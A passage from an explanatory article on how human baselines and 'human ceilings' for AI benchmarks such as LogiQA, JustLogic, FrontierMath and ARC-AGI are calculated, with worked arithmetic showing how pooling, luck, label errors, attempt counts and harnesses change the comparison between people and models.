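In the riddle study, Fascendini and colleagues also restricted the models by running all nine without their extended reasoning modes, while people could take as long as they liked. This is a bit like making people say the first thing that comes to mind, and it may have contributed to the models' tendency to treat too many questions as tricks. It doesn't explain everything, because Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91% overall under the same restriction.

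The models had an advantage on the real riddles, though, because the researchers excluded eight human answers where the participant already knew the riddle but didn't exclude riddles that a model had memorized. When they gave models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it, some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The model average therefore partly measures memory, while the human average measures how well people solve unfamiliar riddles.

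Some researchers go further and credit models with answers they didn't give. Llama 2's answers to Dentella's questions were right 66% of the time. Rakshit and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" after each text, and the correct word had the higher probability on every question. This is good evidence that the model had the relevant information. But it isn't comparable with the human score of 85.2%, because nobody can measure which answer a person was leaning towards before they gave the wrong one.

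The Japanese riddles are a similar case. Mizumoto and colleagues searched the written reasoning of four models for correct answers that the models had considered and then rejected. Grok 4 rejected a correct answer on 48 of 194 riddles, and counting these as correct would raise its score from 37% to 62%, above the human mean. But people presumably also reject right answers sometimes, and the survey recorded only their final answers, so a model's rejected answers shouldn't count either.

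## What is a human ceiling?

Some benchmark papers report a human ceiling beside the human average, to show the best that people can do. The same set of answers can produce very different ceilings, depending on how researchers calculate the ceiling.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer the same ten questions. All three get the same four right. On each of three more, only two people answer correctly, and it is a different pair each time. Only Ana solves another two, and nobody solves the last one. Ana therefore gets eight right, and Ben and Carla get six each.

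| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | The mean of the three scores | 67% |
| Majority vote | Questions that at least two people got right | 70% |
| Best participant | Ana's score | 80% |
| At-least-one score | Questions that anyone got right | 90% |
| Adjudicated answers | Questions the group gets right after settling its disagreements | Depends on the discussion |
| Logical maximum | Questions whose official answer is correct | 100% |

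Adjudication usually involves experts, who discuss the questions they disagree on or let another expert decide. Ana might convince the others on the two questions that only she solved, or they might talk her out of the right answers. If the researchers then use the agreed answers as the answer key, the group scores 100% by definition.

The logical maximum is the score an imaginary person would get by answering every question correctly, so it doesn't depend on how real people perform. It is below 100% only if some official answers are wrong.

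### Three students and 500 questions

*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020), an early logic benchmark, used the at-least-one score as its human ceiling. It contains 8,678 four-option questions from China's civil service exam, which five professionals translated into English. Three postgraduate students answered 500 of the 867 test questions and averaged 86%. The ceiling was 95%, the share of these questions that at least one student answered correctly. On the Chinese version, the average was 88% and the ceiling 96%.

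The best model scored 35.31% in English. The paper's introduction compares this with a human ceiling of 96%, which is the figure for Chinese. Using the Chinese figure widens the gap by only one point, whereas using the English ceiling instead of the English average widens it by nine, from 51 points to 60.

In 2020, models were far behind people whether they were compared with the human average or the human ceiling. The choice matters more now. Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 scored 87.6% on LogiQA 2.0, a revised version of the test. If the old human scores still apply to the new version, that score is slightly above the human average and well below the ceiling.

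An at-least-one score also has a higher chance level than an individual score. If *n* people guess blindly and each guess is right with probability *g*, then

chance that at least one is right = 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ

If three students guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one of them would be right 58% of the time. Their "ceiling" would therefore be 23 points above the best model's score in 2020. With ten students, it would be 94%.

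LogiQA's students averaged 86%, so they clearly weren't guessing, and their ceiling is lower than that average would suggest. If each student had an independent 86% chance on every question, all three would have missed the same question only once or twice in 500, but this happened about 25 times. Some questions must have been hard for all three, or their official answers may have been wrong. Translation probably isn't the main reason, because the ceiling on the Chinese version was only a percentage point higher.

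### How luck produces a perfect score

JustLogic's human ceiling of 100% was the best participant's score. Four of the 18 participants reached it by answering all seven of their questions correctly. Luck alone could have produced these perfect scores, so they don't show that some people are excellent at deduction.

If all 18 participants had the same ability and a 73% chance of answering each question correctly, each would have an 11% chance of a perfect score (0.73⁷). On average, about two of the 18 would get one. There would be an 88% chance of at least one perfect score and a 13% chance of four or more. Some participants probably were better than others, but the perfect scores are weak evidence of it.

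The ceiling depends heavily on how many people take the test and how long it is. Here is the chance that at least one person gets a perfect score, if everyone is right 73% of the time:

| Questions per person | 5 people | 18 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 44% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 20% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 1% | 3% | 17% |

JustLogic would probably have reported a ceiling below 100% if the same participants had each answered 20 questions. It would almost certainly have reported 100% if more participants had answered seven questions each.

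Chen and colleagues now give a 95% interval of 64.6% to 100% for the accuracy of someone who answers seven out of seven questions correctly. The lower end is below the whole group's average. The researchers could have tested whether the four top scorers were really better by giving them new questions. If the four had only been lucky, they would have averaged about 73% on the new questions.

JustLogic could also have reported an at-least-one score, because three people answered each question. If each person is right 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least one of the three is right on 98% of questions (1 − 0.27³), and at least two are right on 82%. The same group could therefore have a human score of 73%, 82%, 98% or 100%, without anybody reasoning any better. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8%, which is above the first two figures and below the other two.

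If three people guessed blindly on questions with three answer options, at least one of them would be right on 70% of questions, which is almost as high as the real participants' average score.

### Eight teams against o4-mini

The best-documented at-least-one score comes from a mathematics competition that used problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Most of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. At launch, no model solved more than 2% of the problems.

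In 2025 Epoch AI brought about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts to MIT to get a human baseline. They worked in eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else got $150.

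Seven of the problems were general ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. To compare reasoning, the organisers chose problems that needed relatively little background or suited the participants. Otherwise, a model's much broader knowledge would have given it a big advantage.

The results put OpenAI's model o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, in the middle of the human scores:

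| | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest teams | 13% | 3 |
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | 5 |
| Best teams | 26% | 6 |
| At least one team | 35% | 8 |

The model therefore scored above the human average, below the best team and further below the at-least-one score. It beat the average team by about half a problem, and Epoch AI treats the two as roughly level.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which could have given o4-mini an unfair advantage. But in a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems, so OpenAI's access probably doesn't explain o4-mini's result.

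#### Why 35% and not 81%?

If each of the eight teams had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, about 81% of the problems would have been solved by at least one team (1 − 0.81⁸). The actual figure was less than half of that.

The calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard, and these weren't. Suppose instead that each team had a 55% chance of solving each of eight problems and no chance of solving the other 15. An average team would then solve 4.4 of the 23 problems, or 19%. Together, the eight teams would almost certainly solve all eight solvable problems, or 35%.

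The real problems weren't divided so neatly, but the teams did have similar strengths and limits. Their members came mostly from Boston's mathematics community, and no team had an expert in all four advanced fields. Every team had 4.5 hours. A team that took the problems one at a time had less than 12 minutes for each. If the members divided the problems among themselves, each problem got 47 to 59 minutes of one person's time. In a survey after the competition, participants reported spending about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. With another day, the teams would probably have raised both the average and the at-least-one score.

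#### From 19% to "30–50%"

Epoch AI thinks the 19% average is a bit low, because no team had all the expertise it needed, and the 35% figure is too high, because it is based on eight tries at each problem. Epoch AI estimates human performance in the competition at about 20% to 30%.

The full benchmark had a larger share of moderately hard problems than the competition did. To estimate how people would do on it, the organisers calculated scores separately for each difficulty tier and weighted them by the tier's share of the full benchmark. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

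| Tier | Competition problems | Share of competition | Share of full benchmark | Weight of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 (graduate) | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13 points |
| 3 (research) | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 points |

This raises the team average to about 30% and the score for problems solved by at least one team to 52%, which is where the suggested baseline of 30% to 50% comes from. But three problems now make up 40% of the total, so if the teams had collectively solved one fewer of those three, the 52% would have been about 39%.

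Epoch AI also doubted the adjustment, because the same weights give o4-mini 37%, while the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. The competition's easier problems may have been unusually easy for their tiers. If that inflated the human scores as much as the model's, the human range would be roughly 15% to 27% instead of 30% to 50%. This isn't a better estimate, because people and models may not benefit equally from easy problems, but the published range is too uncertain to tell when a model has passed it.

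### Giving models the same number of tries

The at-least-one score of 35% counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it, while o4-mini's 22% comes from one attempt per problem. The equivalent for a model is pass@k, the share of questions it answers correctly in at least one of *k* attempts. A fair comparison with the eight teams would therefore use o4-mini's pass@8 on the same 23 problems.

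Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) measured how much repeated attempts help, by running GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times. The last column shows what would have happened if every problem had been equally hard:

| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | If all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
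| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | Over 99.9% |

The same thing happened to the human teams. Extra attempts help GPT-5 only on problems it sometimes solves, and it soon solves all of those. The researcher also ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it still solved none of them.

Eight attempts raised GPT-5's score by about half. If o4-mini had improved by the same proportion in the competition, its score would have risen from 22% to about 32%, or seven problems compared with the teams' eight. This rough estimate relies on a different model and different problems, but it suggests that most of the gap between 22% and 35% came from the number of tries.

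Eight teams also vary more than eight runs of one model, because each team has different people. Combining runs of different models gives a closer comparison in that respect. When Epoch AI combined all its runs of various models, the models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, about twice the best single-run score of 29%. Most of the models could solve much the same problems, but ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 that no other model had.

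Neither pooled score shows what a group could do in practice, because the group would still have to pick out the right answer. If three students give different answers to a LogiQA question and one is right, the at-least-one score counts the question as solved, but without the answer key the students wouldn't know whom to believe. Pass@k is more meaningful in mathematics, where checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. On a multiple-choice test, pass@k becomes useless as k grows, because enough random guesses will solve almost every question.

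A ceiling estimated from repeated attempts also applies only to the model that made them. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would stay below 50% no matter how many times it tried. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on the same tiers. Human ceilings have the same limitation, because a different group could solve problems that the first group couldn't.

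### When the answer key is wrong

Label errors, or wrong official answers, create a false ceiling. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, someone who solves every problem correctly scores about 90%, and the missing 10% looks like a limit of their ability. A model that solves every problem correctly loses the same points. A model that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong answers, as models may have done on BoolQ's question about shower gel.

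FrontierMath turned out to have far more errors than its makers thought. At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews had found errors in about one problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

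Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported "small but critical errors" in 42% of FrontierMath problems after people had checked the flagged ones. According to the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the first three tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, a later set of exceptionally hard problems. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems.

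As of October 2025, no model had solved 125 of the 290 problems tested (43%). The audit corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers (also 43%). These may not be the same problems, because a model can sometimes reach the official answer even when the wording contains an error. But if the official answer is wrong, a model that reasons correctly will fail on every attempt. Wrong official answers therefore probably explain part of the apparent ceiling on model performance.

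The human competition also used the uncorrected problems. If they had errors at the same rate, about ten of the 23 were faulty, and the eight that some team solved would be about 60% of the roughly 13 sound problems, instead of 35% of all 23. The number of faulty problems in such a small selection could be quite different, but this is another reason not to treat 35% as the limit of what those forty people could do.

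#### Checking JustLogic's answers

JustLogic has the opposite problem. Its answer key is very good, but the original human ceiling told us little about people.

Because a program generated the questions, another program can check them. Chen and colleagues took the logical structure behind each question and tried every combination of true and false for its basic sentences. If the statement is true in every combination where all the premises are true, the answer is "true". If it is false in all of them, the answer is "false", and otherwise it is "uncertain". These answers matched the official ones on 6,972 of 7,000 questions, or 99.6%. Every step in the proofs was also valid.

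At that rate, about four of the 1,050 test questions would be mislabeled, and probably none of the 42 that people answered would be. Label errors therefore can't explain why participants got 27% of their answers wrong.

The checker works only on the logic, though, not on the English. One premise says that some people "mistakenly believe" that most roses grow fairly rapidly. JustLogic treats this as a denial that they do. GPT-4o's answer treated the sentence as describing a belief without settling whether it was true, which Chen and colleagues count as a misreading. JustLogic's interpretation is the natural one, but a participant who hesitated over sentences like this could lose points for reasons unrelated to deduction.

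For JustLogic, 100% is nearly right as a logical maximum. Chen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently careful reasoner could in principle answer every question correctly, which would be true even if the best participant had scored 60%.

### Models above every human score

Models have far exceeded all of FrontierMath's human scores. Epoch AI reported that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for the model it describes. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so that model missed one.

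Nobody has rerun the competition with corrected problems or tested teams on Tier 4, so the human and model scores come from different questions. Correcting the teams' questions is unlikely to close the gap, though, because even the generous estimate of eight out of 13 (62%) is well below the model score of 87%. Current models can solve more of these problems than a strong team can in 4.5 hours.

Models haven't passed the at-least-one score of mathematicians in general, which was about 100% from the start. Whoever wrote each problem knew its answer, except where there were errors. The competition organisers had to drop one problem after finding that a participant had written it. If they had invited everyone who wrote a problem, the at-least-one score would have been close to 100%. The 35% depends on which eight teams took part and on the time limit, which the word "ceiling" doesn't convey.

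Some newer benchmarks use problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends tasks well above expert ability, such as open problems whose solutions a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The human at-least-one score was therefore zero at the start. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. By late October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI.

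### What is a ceiling good for?

The best argument for an at-least-one score is that it shows which questions people can solve. A human average of 19% could mean that the problems are hard or that most of them are flawed. If some team gets the official answer to a FrontierMath problem, the problem is almost certainly sound, because nobody could guess the answer. The ARC-AGI puzzles use human solvers in a similar way.

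A human ceiling is a less reliable guide to the share of bad questions on a multiple-choice test, because people can guess the official answer. LogiQA's ceiling is 95%, but up to 12% of its questions could be bad. If the three students had to guess on those questions, at least one of them would still have picked the official answer 58% of the time, so all three would have been wrong on only about 5% of the whole test.

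A ceiling can also show that people can score above the human average. If a model matches an average of 73% and some people reliably score 95%, the model has matched typical participants but not the best ones. For this purpose, the best participant's score is more useful than the at-least-one score, provided that each person answers enough questions to rule out luck. In the competition, the best teams actually scored 26% in one sitting, but no team scored 35%.

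The main objection to at-least-one scores is that they can be higher than any individual's score. This is a serious problem when researchers use them to argue that models are worse than people. In the example at the start, Ana had the best score of the three, 80%. A model that scored 85% would have beaten everyone in the group but still been below the "human ceiling". If seven more people had joined, the ceiling could only have stayed the same or risen, so the model might have looked even worse even if nobody outscored it.

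A ceiling pooled from several people is reasonable for a claim about what a profession can do, as long as the group has some way to find the member who is right. A hospital, for example, sends each patient to the right specialist, and a mathematician who is stuck can ask a colleague. But a company can also run a model eight times, or ask several models, so the model should get the same chance. A pooled ceiling is the wrong comparison for a claim about one person and one attempt, however carefully the researchers collected the scores.

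## How did the ARC-AGI benchmarks choose their human reference?

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks, and each of its three versions uses a different human reference. The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which he co-founded, now runs the series.

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by making every shape fall to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result cell by cell. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells with ten colours, so lucky guesses are very rare. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge.

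### Two testers and 1,729 crowdworkers

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and that, between them, they solved every puzzle. Both figures are real people's scores on a whole test, which is rare among the human ceilings in this field, but two people are too few to show what is typical.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study, *H-ARC*, on the 800 public puzzles. They recruited 1,729 MTurk workers through CloudResearch, paid them $10 and gave most of them five random puzzles each. About ten to twelve people tried each puzzle. Participants had no time limit and three attempts per puzzle, and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

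| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average after one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average after two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average after three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Range for the three-attempt average | 73.3% to 77.2% | 55.9% to 68.9% |
| Solved by at least one person | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ranges show only how much the average could change because some participants quit, and are not confidence intervals. On the evaluation puzzles, 242 of 946 participants left before finishing, which removed 13.3% of the expected data. For the low end, LeGris and colleagues assumed that these people would have failed every puzzle they skipped, and for the high end that they would have solved every one. Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces both ends. Participants tried 86.7% of the puzzles and solved 64.2% of those, so the average is 55.7% if they would have failed all the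 rest and 69.0% if they would have solved them.

The researchers consider both extremes somewhat unrealistic. I would guess the true figure is in the lower half of the range, since people who give up are probably worse at the puzzles than people who stay. The range also doesn't account for sampling error or for participants who stayed but didn't try. One in six people solved none of their evaluation puzzles, and we can't tell from the scores how many of them were careless.

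The human average also depends on the number of attempts allowed. ARC Prize gives models two attempts per test grid, so the matching human average on the evaluation puzzles is 60.2%, not the 64.2% that LeGris and colleagues give as their main estimate. In their results table, they also label the 98.8% as the "best" human result, although it is the share of puzzles that at least one person solved, and nobody tried more than a handful of the 800 puzzles.

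These references are so far apart that whether a model scores above or below people can depend on which one is used. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe this in *ARC-AGI-2* as passing the "nominal human baseline" for the first time. Both scores are above the crowdworkers' average and below the two testers' scores, though the model, the crowdworkers and the testers were each given a different set of puzzles.

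### ARC-AGI-2 and the rule of two solvers

For ARC-AGI-2, the second version, ARC Prize tested people itself. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 participants worked alone at computers in a conference room, mostly at a venue in San Diego. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Their backgrounds varied widely, and Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and anything participants reported about themselves, including experience with programming or puzzles.

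A candidate puzzle remained eligible only if at least two people solved it within their first two attempts. About a third of the candidates had more than one test grid, and a person who got one of them right counted as having solved the puzzle. Chollet and colleagues also report that two independent testers completed each puzzle in the evaluation sets, which mostly removes the concern that puzzles qualified on partial solutions.

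The human score shown beside the model scores is 100% because ARC Prize threw out every puzzle that fewer than two people solved. It isn't any one person's score, since the average participant tried only about 33 of the 1,848 test grids in the pool. The figure describes the puzzles that were kept, and it would have been 100% however badly people did, as long as ARC Prize had enough candidate puzzles to choose from.

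The rule also doesn't guarantee that a puzzle is easy. If nine people tried a puzzle that only one person in nine could solve, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of them solved it, which is enough for the puzzle to pass.

#### What did the average participant score?

Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted across all candidate puzzles. After describing the final selection, Chollet and colleagues give two more averages: 66% across all attempts, and 75% when results are grouped by puzzle. An attempt counted only if the participant looked at the puzzle for more than five seconds, so these averages leave out puzzles that people skipped sooner.

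The human average is probably lower on the puzzles used to test models, because the published averages appear to include the public training set, where ARC Prize put the puzzles that most people found easy. On the semi-private set, the 120 puzzles behind the leaderboard scores, a chart in the paper suggests that about 4.8 people solved each puzzle. ARC Prize said at launch that nine or ten people had tried a typical puzzle, so the average participant would have solved about 48% to 53% of them.

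Some critics of the leaderboard conclude that models passed the human baseline by the end of 2025. By then, software from Poetiq had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, as Chollet and colleagues confirmed. On the leaderboard, which puts people at 100%, that looks like about half of human performance, but it is slightly above the human average of 50%.

I think the critics are right about which comparison matters for a claim about typical people, but 54% was a weak basis for declaring victory. The estimate comes from reading a chart, and the number of people who tried each puzzle ranged from two to ten. If seven people had tried a typical puzzle instead of nine or ten, 4.8 solvers would mean an average of 69%.

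The pay structure may also have lowered the average, because it gave participants a reason to give up quickly on hard puzzles. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, however hard it was. At the median pace of 2.3 minutes per test grid and a 62% success rate, a participant would earn roughly $13 from ten minutes of ordinary puzzles, but at most $5 from ten minutes on one hard puzzle.

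ARC Prize claims that ordinary people with no special training can solve every puzzle, and that its testing established this. Two solvers per puzzle are good evidence of solvability when guessing is practically impossible. But the leaderboard lists the human 100% in the same column as models' accuracy, which makes the claim look broader than it is.

### The in-person study for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

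For the human study in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, held three times a week. They received $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they completed. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. Participants played each game only once, without having seen it before, but could restart the current level.

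The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9, which means many people gave up long before the time limit.

Ten people were supposed to try each ARC-AGI-3 game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. In practice, most of the 25 public games had 10 to 15 players and one had 54, according to the game-by-game results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

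A small group of participants rushed through the games, abandoning hard ones to attempt more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions and said they had misunderstood the incentives. I'm not sure they had, because the bonus was the same for every game and time was limited, as in the previous study, so skipping hard games was a sensible way to earn more. The foundation doesn't say how many sessions it excluded or what counted as rushing.

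Under another rule, a session counted as an attempt only if it included more than 30 actions, so someone who gave up after 20 didn't count as a failure.

#### How many people took part?

ARC Prize reported 458 participants on 14 April 2026 and 486 in the technical report dated six days later. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about software that helps models play such games, repeats the 486, and ARC Prize's later "approximately 500" is presumably the same number rounded. Nobody explains the difference of 28 people, which is too small to matter much. The smaller count might exclude the rushed sessions or predate the last few tests.

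The other totals count different things. The 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and 135 of those games ended up in the benchmark. The 342 recordings ARC Prize has published are individual plays of the 25 public games.

#### How often did people finish?

The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" again means that at least two people completed each game. ARC Prize adds that five or more people typically completed a game, which is true of 16 of the 25 public games. All ten people who played the easiest game completed it, but only two of the 14 who played one of the hardest did.

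The listed results show 145 completions in 342 plays, or 42%. Averaging the 25 games' completion rates, so that the game with 54 players doesn't dominate, gives 45%. The typical participant therefore finished fewer than half of the public games, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as intentionally easier than the private ones.

### How the score works

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level it completes,

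level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *h* is the human reference and *a* is the model's number of actions. A model that needs twice as many actions as the reference gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize chose the square because a plain ratio would give half marks for taking twice as long.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, and unfinished levels score zero. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so a model that misses only the last level can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

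A model can also get extra credit for beating the reference, up to a cap. ARC Prize puts the maximum level score at 115%, but the formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. The difference can matter because extra credit on one level can make up for wasted actions on another. Suppose a model reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game and scores 50% on the last. Its game score is 93% with a cap of 115%, and 100% with a cap of 132%, since no game can score more than 100%.

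### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, the human reference for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the people tested. Critics objected that this compared models with an unusually good player rather than an average one, and that squaring the ratio of human to model actions made ordinary inefficiency look like failure. They also pointed out that the headline comparison used different measures. People were given 100% because someone could complete each game, while models scored below 1% on squared efficiency.

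On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the reference to the median player among those who completed the level and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). If an even number of players finished, the reference is the slower of the two middle players.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for changing its scoring. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice with no way to judge it, and that choice could rule out the shortest route, so a tight reference partly measured luck. Also, a player who easily beat the reference on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the old cap gave no extra credit for beating it.

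If five people complete a level in 10, 14, 20, 30 and 40 actions, the old reference is 14 and the new one is 20.

| Player | Actions | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 100% | 115% |
| Person 2 | 14 | 100% | 115% |
| Person 3 | 20 | 49% | 100% |
| Person 4 | 30 | 22% | 44% |
| Person 5 | 40 | 12% | 25% |
| Model | 28 | 25% | 51% |

Changing the reference doubles the model's score, even though the model plays the same way. The five people average 57% under the old reference and 80% under the new one, so even people who finish the level average less than the 100% that is supposed to represent them.

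Both references exclude people who didn't finish the level. If five more people had tried it and given up, the reference would still be 20, but scoring them zero would lower the average for all ten people to 28% under the old rule and 40% under the new one. The omission matters most on the last levels, because they have the most weight and only people who finished all the earlier levels reach them.

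The change also has no effect when only two or three people finish, because both rules then use the second-best player as the reference. This happened on the final level of five of the 25 public games.

ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and models. This is plausible for models because their scores were so low. The best score in the technical report's launch table is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, and doubling it would add only half a percentage point. It is harder to see why people would gain so little when the reference moved from a very good player to a middling one.

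The forum user momom2 still objected to the median, and called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had picked measures that would produce it. This judges their motive too harshly, since ARC Prize published the rules and recordings that make the criticism possible. But momom2 is right that setting people to 100% by definition hides how many of them failed. In the same post, momom2 predicted that the metric would work almost like a yes/no test of matching the best human, but models later scored 18%, 39%, 63% and many other values in between.

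### How do the latest models compare?

#### ARC-AGI-2

Models now score close to the 100% that ARC Prize uses for people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner, and that four teams passed 85%. These systems must run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an openly available model, that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

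A score of 91.25% is below the two-solver reference but far above the average participant's score, whether that average is 50% or 75%. The 50% estimate comes from a different set from the 91.25% score, but this makes little difference because ARC Prize matched human accuracy on the private and semi-private sets to within one percentage point.

#### ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified result in July 2026 was 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

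The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it decides to write down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the history when it gets long. Faisal reports newer results, and the table shows the best scores for each model:

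| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

All these scores use the same human reference, the median number of actions taken by people who finished each level. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported in November.

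GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's summary wrongly calls the reference the "median tested human". By ARC Prize's own definition, it is the median of only the people who finished the level. If five of ten people finish, the median finisher is the third-best of the ten, so the model beat a stronger reference than the summary suggests.

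#### Which harness is the fair one?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two results. The headline is overstated, because the Provider Adapter lets the model keep its own earlier thinking, as the people in San Francisco could, but gives it no information about the games.

OpenAI had made this case in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one public game with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Eight of the 11 people who played the game had also completed it. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions the people had, while the Standard harness is useful for comparing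 models from different companies under one set of rules.

Other harnesses help the model more. Software by Zeng and colleagues has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. They report about 99% on the public games, but ARC Prize hasn't verified this. When a game scored below 80, their method reran it with another model and kept the better result. Frieder's competition entry, which scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, let the model keep files and reusable scripts. The human participants had one try and couldn't run code or use a scratch pad.

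#### What would an average person score?

ARC Prize doesn't report its participants' average score on the scale it uses for models, but the published results set an upper limit for some games. Exactly ten people played five of the public games, and the results list how many levels each person completed. Because some levels were unfinished, the participants could have averaged at most 67% on those games, even with perfect efficiency. They also wasted actions, which lowered their scores, and the semi-private games that models play are harder.

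GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% with the Standard harness may already have been above the average participant's, even though the human line is at 100%. Its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter was clearly above the average, because that score requires finishing practically every level, and people left more than half of the easier public games unfinished.

People were much cheaper, though, which the score doesn't reflect because it counts only moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid participants roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

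## How should a human baseline be collected and reported?

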